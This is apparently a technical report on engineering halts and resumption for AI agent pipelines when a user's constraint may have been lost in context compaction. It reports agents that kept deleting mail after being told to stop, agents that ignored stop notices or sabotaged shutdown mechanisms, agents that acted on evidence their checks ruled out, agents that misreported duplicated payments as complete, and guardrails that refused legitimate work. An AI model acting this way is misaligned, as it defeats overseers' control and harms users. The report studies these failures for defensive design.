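*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, notes that an immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or in physical contact with a person or object. It recommends moving instead to whatever condition is least risky for the task. For instance, a robot holding a heavy box might lower it before cutting power to its arm.

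Yue's inbox had a safe state, because mail that an agent leaves alone stays where it is, but a pipeline that has copied half a database to a new server may not have one. The designer of such a pipeline needs to specify in advance which steps finish or reverse the operation, and keep those steps available when everything else is blocked. This differs from a restricted mode, which allows ordinary work to continue with fewer powers.

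### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

The voting formulas require a failure rate, λ, and nobody has one for a language model. Lundteigen and Rausand assume identical, independent sensors that fail at random times and at a constant average rate, which engineers can estimate from thousands of similar sensors in use. A language model judge's errors depend on the wording of the rule, the length of the summary and the model version. It may accept the same weakened rule every time and never miss a plainly worded one. A test can measure how often a judge errs on a particular collection of summaries, but the result may not hold for later users or models.

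IEC 61508 treats software errors as systematic faults, to be controlled through careful design and testing, because a program does not wear out as a switch does. By contrast, AECL's safety analysis of the Therac-25 put the probability that the computer would select the wrong treatment mode at four in a billion, without justifying the number. A claim that three judges together fail once in 2,500 cases would deserve similar suspicion if it came only from multiplying their individual error rates.

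The formulas also apply only when emergencies are rare. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, limits λT/2 to systems that have to act no more than once a year and no more than twice per proof test. An agent clearing out an inbox might propose a forbidden deletion every few seconds. If its gate failed silently, the damage would follow almost at once, long before a yearly test could reveal the fault. The pipeline would need to test the gate just before the risky work began.

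Proof testing carries over better than the formulas do. A technician tests a guard by opening the door and checking that the press stops. Developers could remove a known constraint from a copy of a real summary and check that the judge flags the omission, or send a forbidden request to a gate connected to a dummy mailbox and check that the gate blocks it. Repeating these tests after every model update would reveal a checker that had stopped working. The formulas assume that a proof test restores the checker to a known good condition, but these tests would not do that, because passing the test for one rule provides limited evidence about others.

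The hardest difference to overcome is that a sensor can't measure what a rule means. A guard door is either open or closed, and when three pressure sensors disagree, an engineer can find out which one is wrong. Three judges that disagree about a vague rule such as "leave anything sensitive alone" may all be working properly, and a majority vote would not establish what the owner meant. The verdict stays unknown, so the decision whether to stop has to depend on whether stopping would do more harm than the lost rule might have prevented.

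## Comparing the cost of a stall with the cost of a lost constraint

When a check returns an unknown verdict, the harm from stopping is fairly predictable, while the harm from continuing is uncertain. Engineers usually compare the two by expected cost, multiplying each possible harm by its probability. The result depends on rough estimates, but the calculation shows which estimates matter and when a rough one is good enough.

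Let p be the probability that the constraint is lost, given an unknown verdict, and q the probability that the agent then violates it. If a violation does harm L, continuing does pqL of harm on average. Halting does harm H, which includes the delay and the time someone spends restarting the work. Halting does less harm on average when L is greater than H/(pq). For example, if continuing after an unknown verdict leads to a violation one time in ten, halting is better when a violation does more than ten times as much harm as a halt.

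Restricting the agent costs D, the value of the work it can no longer do, and leaves a share r of pqL, the expected loss from continuing. The total cost is D + rpqL. Restricting is better than continuing when D is less than (1 − r)pqL, and better than halting when D + rpqL is less than H, the cost of halting.

All these costs must be in the same unit. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, calculates the cost of a human review by multiplying the time it takes by the reviewer's hourly rate. The same method works for the cost of restarting a halted job.

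### Estimating the probabilities

Bayes' rule gives p, the probability that a constraint with an "unknown" verdict was lost, from the base rate of loss and the behavior of the check. Suppose summaries lose 19% of constraints, as Salle and colleagues found in real programming sessions. Suppose also that the check returns "unknown" for 50% of lost constraints and 5% of surviving ones. Out of 1,000 constraints, 190 are lost, and 95 of those get an unknown verdict. About 41 of the 810 surviving constraints also get one. So 95 of the 136 unknown verdicts are for lost constraints, which makes p about 70%.

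In this example, p rises from 19% to 70% because unknown verdicts are ten times as common for lost constraints as for surviving ones. That ratio might be realistic when two judges disagree, since a summary that has mangled a rule is harder to judge than one that repeats it. But a network timeout is about equally likely whether or not the rule survived, so it leaves p at 19%. A pipeline should therefore record why a verdict is unknown. It should also use the base rate for the kind of rule being checked. With Salle and colleagues' 36.8% loss rate for scope exclusions, the same check would give a p of about 85%.

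Estimates of q vary even more. In the same programming sessions, agents violated about 14% of all the dropped constraints, compared with 38% in Chen's sessions, which always tested the rule. q also depends on how the rule is lost. Assuming that every forbidden action Sun and colleagues recorded followed a weakened rule, q was about a third after repeated compression and about four fifths when the handoff left the recipient to sort out the approval.

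Measuring q by running the agent without the rule can give too low a figure. DeepSeek-V4 took the forbidden action in 59% of Chen's sessions after compaction, but in 37% of sessions where it had never received the rule. Chen attributes this to the summary, which presents the pending task as normal while leaving out the rule. Each figure comes from only 27 sessions, so the difference could be due to chance.

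With p at 70% and q at 14%, pq is about 10%. Suppose a halt costs 30 minutes of someone's time, while restriction costs 5 minutes and leaves a tenth of the risk. The expected costs, in minutes, are then:

| Harm from a violation | Continue | Restrict | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 3 | 5.3 | 30 |
| 10 hours | 60 | 11 | 30 |
| 100 hours | 600 | 65 | 30 |

Continuing is best if a violation does less than about 55 minutes of harm, and halting is best above about 42 hours. Restricting the agent is best in between. Halting is better than restriction above 42 hours only because restriction leaves a tenth of the risk. If restriction left none, it would be better than halting at any level of harm, as long as D was less than H. When the stakes are high, covering every dangerous action therefore matters more than letting the agent do a lot of other work.

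### What the inbox test implies

In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, compaction dropped the rule in 75 of 100 sessions. The agent deleted mail in 28 of those 75 sessions and in 2 of the other 25. If a perfect check had halted the pipeline every time the rule was dropped, it would have stopped 75 sessions and prevented 28 of the 30 violations. The other 47 halts would have been unnecessary, because the agent deleted no mail in those sessions.

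Halting is therefore worthwhile when 28 violations do more harm than 75 halts, or when one violation does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as one halt. If restarting a session takes 20 minutes, the break-even point is a violation whose harm is equivalent to losing about 54 minutes. Because the 75 sessions came from only 15 summaries, the true break-even point could plausibly be from about 1.6 to 5.6 times the harm of a halt.

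| Response after compaction | Sessions stopped | Sessions with deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 30 |
| Repeat the rule | 0 | 13 |
| Halt if the rule was dropped | 75 | 2 |
| Halt every session | 100 | 0 |
| Remove the delete tool | 0 | 0 |

Repeating the rule prevented 17 violations with almost no overhead, so halting should be compared with repeating the rule rather than with doing nothing. Halting leaves 11 fewer violations than repeating the rule but requires 75 stops, which raises the break-even ratio from 2.7 to about 6.8. Halting every session, including those where the rule survived, would add 25 stops and prevent only 2 more violations. Those extra stops would be worthwhile only if a violation were more than 12.5 times as harmful as a halt.

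Removing the delete tool is the best option here. The figure of zero is certain because the agent had no other tool for deleting mail. Since the task was only to suggest deletions, D would have been close to zero until the user approved one. In most tasks, the work the user wants is harder to separate from the forbidden action. If the user had asked the agent to delete newsletters but keep everything from the bank, for example, removing the tool would have blocked the task.

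The harm in this test was also modest. The delete tool moved mail to the trash, and in the sessions described in the paper the agent deleted between one and ten emails. An owner who noticed could restore them within minutes, so a 20-minute restart might not be worthwhile, but one who did not notice might miss something important. Owners can use the ratio to judge this for themselves, so the researchers don't have to assign a value to a lost email. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) takes a similar approach to interruptions. Because users value their attention differently, it reports the value of attention at which two ways of asking are equally good, and each user can compare that with their own.

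### How false alarms add up

A check that runs at every step can halt most long jobs even if it is usually right. If each step independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 63% of 100-step runs will stop at least once (1 − 0.99^100). If the chance is 0.1%, about 10% will.

Published false alarm rates are mostly above 0.1%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the auto mode classifier's fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A second stage, which reasons about the flagged actions, cut this to 0.4%. Even at that rate, a third of runs with 100 checked actions would contain a false alarm. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test in which generic monitors flagged about 70% of successful attacks on agents, but also 29.3% of harmless runs. In a run of 20 steps, a false alarm rate of just 1.7%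 per step would produce that 29.3%.

False alarms in real pipelines are unlikely to be independent. A check that misreads an unusual file name may raise a false alarm every time the agent uses that file, so the alarms cluster in fewer runs. The simple formula then overstates how many runs stop, but the affected runs are harder to finish.

Checking less often can limit the problem. A pipeline that compacts its history three times and checks only the summaries has three chances of a false alarm instead of a hundred. Anthropic skips the classifier for edits inside the project folder, because developers can review and undo them through version control. More precise checks also help, as Santos-Grueiro found by requiring only the applicable rules instead of the whole registry.

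Another way is to make each alarm less disruptive. In Claude Code's auto mode, a blocked agent receives the reason and tries something else, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. The program turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a block, according to Anthropic. If every block had stopped the session, someone would have had to restart all of those sessions.

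Reducing false alarms usually lets more violations through. Anthropic's second stage raised the share of missed dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%, in a sample of 52. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage avoids about 780 false alarms for every extra dangerous action it misses. If each false alarm leads to a ten-second retry, avoiding 780 saves a little over two hours, so the second stage is not worth using when a missed dangerous action does more harm than a delay of that length. If each false alarm stops the session for 20 minutes, avoiding 780 saves 260 hours. The best setting for a check therefore depends on what the pipeline does after an alarm.

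*AgentGuard* (2026) measured the work lost to blocking more directly, by testing a system that learns guardrails from coding agents' past failures. Compared with Claude Code alone, the guardrails raised the share of fully successful runs from 21.7% to 35.0%, where success meant finishing the harmless work and handling the dangerous step correctly. They also refused legitimate work in 19.3% of the 300 runs, and completion of harmless tasks fell from 49% to 42%. The paper reports no evidence of a systematic loss because this fall was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of 17 percentage points to a gain of 3, so a substantial loss is quite possible. In 8.3% of runs, the guardrails reduced the amount of harmless work completed without improving safety.

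### Whether models weigh these costs themselves

A pipeline could leave the decision to the agent. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) studies how language models choose between acting on their own answer and passing the decision to a person. Escalating costs c_l, the person's time, and a wrong action costs c_w. If the language model is right with probability a, acting costs (1 − a)c_w on average, so escalating costs less when a is below 1 − c_l/c_w. For example, if an error costs four times as much as asking, the language model should escalate whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right.

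This is the same comparison as the one between pqL and H. An action after an unknown verdict goes right with probability 1 − pq, the harm L replaces c_w, and the harm from halting, H, replaces c_l. If pq is 10%, continuing is 90% likely to go right, so the pipeline should stop only if an error does more than ten times as much harm as stopping.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models handled four kinds of prediction, using records of what people did: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each prompt included a hint and its accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved. The model made a prediction, then either acted on it or escalated. The researchers varied the hint's accuracy to find the level at which each model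 escalated half the time, which they call the model's implicit threshold.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio (error to escalation) for which it is right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

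The last column follows from the formula. GPT-5-mini behaves as if an error were about twice as bad as a question, while GPT-5-nano behaves as if it were 11 times as bad. A threshold over 100% comes from extending a fitted line and means the model would escalate more than half the time even with a perfect hint. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. None of the eight is a current leading model, so the spread between models matters more than the individual numbers. A company that replaces one model with another may unintentionally change how often its agent stops.

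The researchers then removed the hint and used each model's escalation rate to infer how accurate it believed it was. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, at 80% against an actual 78%, but in individual conditions its self-estimate was as much as 38 points too low on loans and 27 points too high on toxic comments. These self-estimates are indirect, so a model that escalates loans because lending seems sensitive would look underconfident even if it judged its accuracy correctly. The subject can matter, since in a separate test on moral dilemmas, models escalated 68% to 100% of the time and mostly ignored the hint.

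Prompting helped when the models also had room to reason. The researchers told two models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, and scored how often each made the cheaper choice:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning worked better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on answers that read the accuracy from the hint, worked out the expected cost of acting, and compared it with the cost of escalating. The model then made the right choice almost every time, across six cost ratios and on film preferences, a subject it had not been trained on.

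The model got its near-perfect score with a hint that supplied the probability, so it only had to multiply that by the cost ratio. Without the hint, the trained model made up an accuracy figure, typically 75% to 85%, and made the right choice about 84% of the time. At a cost ratio of four, where the exact figure matters most, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time. A pipeline can do the multiplication in ordinary code. After an unknown verdict, it lacks the probability, and the training did not help the model find that.

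### What a wrong probability costs

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) works out how much a bad estimate can cost. In its setup, a small model keeps estimating its chance of success as it works and can hand the task to a larger model. At the last step, the small model should hand over if the larger model's chance of success exceeds its own by more than the handover cost divided by the cost of a wrong answer. If the larger model never failed, this rule would match DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's formula.

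At the break-even probability, handing over and continuing have the same expected loss. At any other probability, their expected losses differ by L times the distance from break-even. The model makes the wrong choice only if its estimate and the true probability are on opposite sides of break-even, so the true probability's distance from break-even cannot exceed the error in the estimate. The average extra loss is therefore at most L times the average error. If a violation wastes 100 hours and the estimates are off by 5 percentage points on average, bad estimates waste at most 5 hours per decision on average.

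Shaikh concludes that better estimates matter more than a better decision rule. The bound only limits the damage, so it does not prove this by itself, but his simulation shows the danger of poor estimates. He made some of the failing cases look like successes to the small model. As their share rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the handover rate fell from 47% to 37% even though the model needed help more often. A judge that confidently accepts a weakened rule causes the same problem.

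The simulation also shows the value of waiting for more evidence. A rule that compared only handing over immediately with finishing alone handed over 68% of tasks and reached 93.4% accuracy. A rule that accounted for what later steps might reveal handed over 40% and reached 96.0%. Similarly, after a timeout, a pipeline could let the agent keep reading mail while the check reruns, and delay the decision until the agent is about to change something.

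In Shaikh's small test with real models, handing programming tasks from a small model to a larger one partway through raised the share solved from 62.3% to 74.7%, with about as much generated text as when the small model worked alone. The test used one pair of models, one set of 257 tasks and a fixed threshold. The larger model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the small one failed, so handing over a hard task often did not solve it.

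Developers can estimate these quantities by experiment. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) copies a test environment at each decision point and tries every permitted move, such as acting, gathering evidence or asking, in a separate copy. It records whether each copy ends in success, how much interaction it needs and whether a critical error occurs. It then trains a model to predict these outcomes. For a lost constraint, a developer could run an agent on a dummy mailbox with and without the constraint in its summary. This would give a usable q for that agent and task, but the developer would have to measure it again for a new model version.

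### Where average costs mislead

An average treats a 1% chance of losing 100 hours of work as equal to the certain loss of one hour. That may be acceptable for an individual inbox, but it is a poor guide when the worst outcome would end a business or injure someone, because such a loss can't be averaged out over many attempts. The calculation also stops being useful if L has no clear upper limit, since a large enough guess at L can justify halting however small the probability. Halting before an irreversible action, such as deleting mail without a backup, also keeps open the choice to act later. Comparing L with H leaves out the value of that choice unless the designer adds it to L.

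Many runs can also fail together. Suppose 1,000 runs each have a 1% chance of a violation. If the runs are independent, about ten go wrong, and almost never more than 25. If they all depend on the same faulty component, there could instead be a 1% chance that all 1,000 go wrong on the same day. The average is ten in both cases, but the second is much harder to survive. Shared failure is realistic for lost constraints, since Chen found that violations depended heavily on which model wrote the summary, and a company normally uses one summarizer for all its agents.

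Halts can also happen at the same time, so H is not reliably constant. On June 12, 2025, a policy change with blank fields reached Google's databases around the world within seconds. It crashed Service Control, the system that checks quotas and policies for requests to Google's cloud services, according to Google's incident report as quoted by Willison (2025). Effects lasted from just before 11 am until after 6 pm Pacific time, and ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* explains that the restarting systems overloaded the infrastructure they relied on. Google decided to make the check fail open, according to the copy of its report published by Ventrata. That is sensible for a quota check, because a customer who exceeds a limit for an hour does much less harm than a worldwide halt. The same change would be much harder to justify for a check on who may delete data.

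Restarting halted agents could create a similar backlog. If one person needs five minutes to restart each run, clearing 1,000 simultaneous halts would take about 83 hours. Estimating the delay at five minutes per halt would therefore be far too low for an outage of the checker, though it would be right for an isolated fault.

Sometimes the delay itself is dangerous. In December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic signals across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request remote confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators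 might have had to free them in a particular order. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the prospect of hundreds of stalled cars after an earthquake, flood or fire.

Waymo had introduced the confirmations out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. It responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. H had grown with the fleet, but the rule for stopping had not changed. An agent pipeline that grows from ten runs to 10,000 also needs its stopping rule reviewed.

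The probability p that the constraint was lost is the hardest number to obtain. Published loss rates range from 19% in real programming sessions to 83% in long transcripts with inserted rules, and nobody knows how much an unknown verdict from a given check should change them. If the verdict carries no information at the lower rate, p is 19%. If the verdict is ten times as likely for lost constraints as for surviving ones at the higher rate, p is 98%. With q at 38%, the break-even ratio of harm to halting cost ranges from about 14 in the first case to 2.7 in the second.

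That range is still enough to decide many cases. When a violation would be 20 times as bad as a halt, halting is better across the whole range. When it would be only twice as bad, continuing is better, because even if the constraint were certain to be lost, a violation would follow only 38% of the time. A better estimate of p is worth getting only when the ratio is between these two. An attacker can invalidate all these estimates, so a loss rate measured in ordinary sessions does not apply to an agent that reads mail from strangers. Chen raised violations from 0% to 65% by optimizing the text that an agent reads, in a model that had resisted a fixed version of the attack.

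### A fixed rule for some actions

In some situations, these weaknesses are a reason to replace the calculation with a fixed rule, such as never taking an irreversible action on an unknown verdict. The rule doesn't use estimates of p or q, so an attacker gains nothing by distorting them. It is also easy to test, because an engineer can force an unknown verdict and confirm that the pipeline blocks the action. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models gives similar reasons for its few absolute prohibitions, which are kept for some especially high-stakes behavior. Fixed rules can make a model's behavior more predictable, transparent and testable. Auto mode has "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets to an outside service. Anthropic says a user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

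The same constitution warns that people and models can apply fixed rules badly in unexpected situations or follow them too rigidly. For trivial actions, the waste is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent may have lost a rule about how to name files, and a wrong name takes five minutes to fix. With pq at 10%, continuing wastes half a minute on average, while a 30-minute halt wastes 60 times as much. If the pipeline halts like this several times a day, its users will probably look for a way to switch the check off, as factory workers do with guards that trip too often.

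Limiting the rule to irreversible actions avoids most of this waste, because actions such as renaming a file are easy to undo. It also works when the verdict is unknown, since the pipeline can classify its next action without knowing what the lost constraint prohibited. Anthropic graded harm in real sessions on a scale of this kind, where 0 was a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company. A designer could set a fixed response for actions at the top of such a scale and use expected cost to decide on those lower down.

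Someone still has to decide whether each action is reversible, and the answer can change with circumstances. Moving mail to the trash is reversible until the mail program empties the trash. If the owner won't be back before then, the pipeline should treat the move as a deletion.

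## Halting: making a stop hold and resuming safely

A rule against taking irreversible actions when the survival check's verdict is unknown works only if the pipeline stops. Suppose an agent is paying 200 supplier invoices, and the owner has told it not to pay one supplier, Hartley, until she has checked Hartley's new bank details. After 120 payments, the software compacts the agent's history and the survival check times out. The agent has also sent payment 121, and the bank has not responded.

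To halt this run, the software has to block further payments and deal with payment 121, which is already under way. It also has to save a list of paid invoices, because a restarted agent could otherwise pay suppliers twice. It has to record why the run stopped, or someone could restart it while the rule about Hartley is still missing. Finally, it has to set a condition for resuming, such as a successful check.

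### Telling the model to stop

Yue repeatedly told her agent to stop, but it kept deleting mail. OpenClaw's release notes (2026) from the same month list new phrases that make the program itself abort, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". Yue had typed much the same words, though the notes don't mention her inbox. A phrase works only if it is the whole message, so "stop deleting my mail" would presumably still go to the model as ordinary text.

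*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop* (Munirathinam, 2026) measured how agents respond to a stop notice in the middle of a task. The agents were checking a server's disk space, memory and load, and the notice arrived after their first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both now old, finished the job in all 40 trials. They acknowledged the notice every time it appeared as a message in the conversation, but never mentioned it when it appeared at the end of a command's output. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of trials.

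Munirathinam then added a program that ended the agent's loop as soon as the notice appeared. It stopped all 120 runs across six models. When the same task relied on cooperation, 23% of runs stopped. The server check only read data, so the models may have treated finishing it as harmless. But *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to complete a task, even after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

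Newer models also carry on after finding a good reason to stop. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 recent models on data-analysis tasks from industry in which a failed check rules out the next step. For example, if a gauge is too unreliable, statistics based on its readings are worthless. The models correctly continued at 92% of decision points where the check passed, but correctly held back at only 19% of matching points where it failed. In 174 of the errors, the agent got the right result for the check, then ran the analysis that this result ruled out.

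This strict scoring counts a forbidden calculation even if the agent leaves it out of its report. Experts who reviewed a sample of reports estimated that agents acted on invalid evidence at 47% of the failed checks they reached. Telling the models that stopping was acceptable raised the top-ranked model's share of correct stops from 23% to 79%, but lowered its share of correct decisions to continue from 82% to 67%. The other 12 models stayed below 50% on correct stops. A prompt can therefore make stopping more likely, but code has to control whether the next payment leaves the account.

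### Actions that get past a stop

The program's own stop functions can also fail. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested how six open-source frameworks for building agents handle pauses, cancellations and timeouts. The main tests used tiny workflows with no language model. Their tools wrote to a log, which showed whether an action took effect before or after the stop and how many times. Khan defined what would count as a failure before running each test.

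| Framework | Another action runs during an approval pause | Action repeats on resumption | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
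| CrewAI | No approval pause to test | Not tested | Yes | No, but it reports the timeout only after the action lands |

Both versions of LangGraph repeat actions because they resume by rerunning the interrupted step from the beginning. If the step sent a payment and then paused for approval, resuming sends the payment again. The three frameworks that passed this test keep a record of completed work.

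Whether a tool can be cancelled depends on how it runs. All five Python frameworks failed to cancel a tool running on a separate thread, which Python cannot interrupt. Khan also tested three of them with interruptible tools, and all three cancelled those cleanly. OpenAI's toolkit avoids some late actions by rejecting a timeout setting for any tool it can't interrupt. This is sensible because the developer learns about the problem before the agent runs.

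When an agent starts several actions in one step, an approval pause holds only the action that needs approval, and the others go ahead. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions in the same step as the pause ran during it, while none of the 694 scheduled for later did. So if the agent sends payments 121, 122 and 123 together and only the first needs approval, the other two go out while the owner is deciding.

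This may be rare in everyday use, since models mostly made changes one at a time on a customer-service benchmark. But when Khan gave GPT-4o tasks with two separate changes, such as deploying software and notifying the team, it issued both at once in all 500 runs. A payment run consists almost entirely of separate changes, so it is more exposed to this problem than a typical support conversation.

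Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that every outside action has to pass through. When a tool submits an action, SoundGate refuses it if someone has cancelled the run, if SoundGate has already released the same action, or if a person has rejected it. If the action needs approval, SoundGate holds it until a decision arrives. Otherwise it releases the action. The tool carries out an action only after SoundGate releases it. A thread left over from a cancelled run can keep computing, but SoundGate will refuse its payment request.

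SoundGate blocked every fault Khan had found in the six frameworks. In 1,200 sessions with live models on tasks chosen to trigger the approval fault, an action ran during the pause in 215 sessions without SoundGate and in none with it. In 20 customer-service sessions, it let through all 20 legitimate changes and added about a millisecond to each.

SoundGate works only for actions that pass through it, so a developer who forgets to connect one tool leaves a gap. Khan closes most of this gap with an operating-system rule that lets tools reach only SoundGate on the network. The forgotten tool then fails with an error on first use, which the developer is likely to notice. If SoundGate is down, the tools do not act. SoundGate also cannot recall an action it has already released, so payment 121 may still go through.

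Switching to a workflow engine solves only part of the problem. Khan tested Temporal, which records each completed action, and found that it didn't repeat actions when a run resumed. However, other actions still ran during approval pauses and after timeouts, and cancellation worked only if the tool regularly reported back to Temporal.

### How much to stop

A halt can cover one action, one branch of the pipeline or all of it. SoundGate holds a single action and lets everything else continue, which is enough when the only doubt is whether the owner approved payment 121. A summary that may have dropped a rule is a wider problem, because that rule could apply to anything the agent does next.

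Suppose one agent pays suppliers, another matches invoices to orders, and a third reminds customers who owe money. If the paying agent's summary is in doubt, the halt should cover that agent and any agent it has briefed since the compaction. If it hasn't briefed the other two, they can continue from their own instructions. But if a faulty update to the summarizer has affected all three, or the software kept no record of which agent briefed which, the whole pipeline has to stop.

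The halt should also cover every other way of producing the same effect, since an agent that can't use the payment tool may try the bank's website. A preflight check avoids some of this trouble by stopping the pipeline before the model proposes anything, although actions from earlier steps may still be under way.

Khan notes that agents which keep reading during a narrow halt can plan from information that is about to change. The matching agent might list invoice 121 as unpaid a minute before the bank confirms the payment. Any payment the agents then propose still has to pass SoundGate, but the software should refresh such lists before work resumes.

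### Work that is half finished

When the bank doesn't answer, payment 121 may never have reached it, may have gone through with the reply lost, or may still be in progress. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live*, Li (2026) tested nine recent models in 25,930 sessions with simulated services such as billing, email and software deployment, and introduced faults of this kind. When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models checked the records before retrying and duplicated the action in 0.5% of sessions. When the request was still in progress, the same check found nothing, and they duplicated the action in 56% of sessions. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of all sessions with a duplicate.

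Li proves that checking alone can't solve this unless there is a known limit on how long a request can take. If the bank never received the request, the agent must eventually send it again to finish the job. But if the first request is only slow, the agent sees exactly the same things until that request takes effect, so it sends the request again at the same point and the supplier is paid twice.

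Waiting works when the delay is short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a two-minute wait gave the correct result in 99% of sessions. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, an hour's wait was enough in only 84%.

An idempotency key is more reliable. It is a label sent with a request, and the service carries out only one request with each label. When Li made every service accept keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries of slow requests that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried, so the program should create the keys itself.

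With a key based on the invoice number, the software can halt without first determining whether payment 121 went through. It can record the status as unknown and resend the payment later with the same key, which prevents a duplicate. It should resend only after restoring the rule, because invoice 121 might be Hartley's and the key does not establish that the payment is allowed.

Some half-finished work needs undoing instead. *Mnemosyne* (2026) distinguishes an exact undo from a restore, which returns the system to a saved checkpoint. In a database migration, removing a newly added empty column is an exact undo. Restoring yesterday's backup resets the database but does not recall emails the application has sent since. Effects outside the system need compensation, a new action that offsets the old one, such as a request for a refund. The order matters too, and *Mnemosyne* rejects any compensation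 that would leave later records depending on a cancelled one.

A saga is a process in which each step has a compensating step. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends specifying the compensation when authorizing the action. It also warns that undoing one agent's work is harder when several agents have changed the same data. Services that split an action into phases add another complication. Khan points out that if a card payment is authorized first and charged later, rejecting the charge leaves the authorization in place, so someone still has to release it.

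Developers could ask the model to undo its own steps, but *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) notes that the model must then infer the details from its context, and is more likely to make mistakes as that context gets more complex. A doubtful summary makes this worse, because it may have dropped payment references along with the rule. A log kept by the program avoids the problem. Rollback mechanisms of any kind are uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found them in only 27 of 435 works.

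After an unknown verdict, the pipeline should usually freeze the work and wait to undo it. The rule may have survived, in which case reversing 120 correct payments would only do harm. Undoing can also break the rule. For example, rolling back a migration by deleting the copied records would violate "do not delete anything until I confirm". Undoing immediately makes sense mainly when the half-finished state is harmful, such as when an application is writing some orders to the old database and some to the new one.

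### Restoring the rule before resuming

A checkpoint saved at the moment of the halt contains the doubtful summary, so loading it still leaves the software unable to tell whether the rule survived. Asking the agent to list its rules doesn't help, because it would read them from that summary. The software has to go back to the owner's original message, in the stored history or a registry of rules. It should also look for later messages that changed or lifted the rule, since the owner may have finished checking Hartley's bank details an hour ago. If the original is gone, the software has to ask the owner what the rule was.

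Going back to a checkpoint from before the compaction would restore the rule, but the agent would have no memory of payments made since. The software therefore needs a separate record of completed actions. After a crash, SoundGate reads its log of released actions and cancelled runs before accepting anything new. If an earlier part of the log is unreadable, it does not start, because it might otherwise release an action twice.

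Once the software has the original rule, it can put the exact wording into the agent's context and run the survival check again. It should then compare the rule with every payment made since the last successful check, in case the agent has already paid Hartley. It should settle payment 121 and unblock the rest only after this comparison.

In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), agents that received a new or changed instruction partway through a web task often continued with outdated assumptions. Similarly, an agent that had planned to pay Hartley next may still do so after the rule is back in its context. It is safer to discard the old plan and have the agent make a new one, with a gate on payments to Hartley in case the new plan repeats the mistake.

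Resumed agents may also phrase the same request differently. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) cites research showing that this makes simple retries unsafe after a restore. If a key is calculated from the full text of a request, changing one word in the payment note changes the key, and the bank treats the retry as a new payment. Basing the key on the invoice number keeps it the same across retries. If a retry has the same key but a different amount, a service that follows the payment company Stripe's rules rejects it, so someone can investigate.

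### Whether a halted pipeline has simply failed

The owner wanted 200 invoices paid and got 120, so distinguishing the halt from a failure may seem pointless. Bhatia and Neuman make this objection using an assistant that pays a holding deposit on a rental flat. The letting agency's agent then demands the user's complete bank history and biometric ID. A security monitor correctly stops the process, and the user loses both the deposit and the flat. A person could have negotiated, or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy.

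They conclude that when a halt would cause an irreversible loss, the system should let the user choose before it aborts. This is a good reason to design halts around the user's situation, though it depends on the user being available. It is less convincing as a case against halting at all, since continuing would have sent the documents without asking the user. They also want each halt to produce a short summary of what is complete, undone, pending and irreversible.

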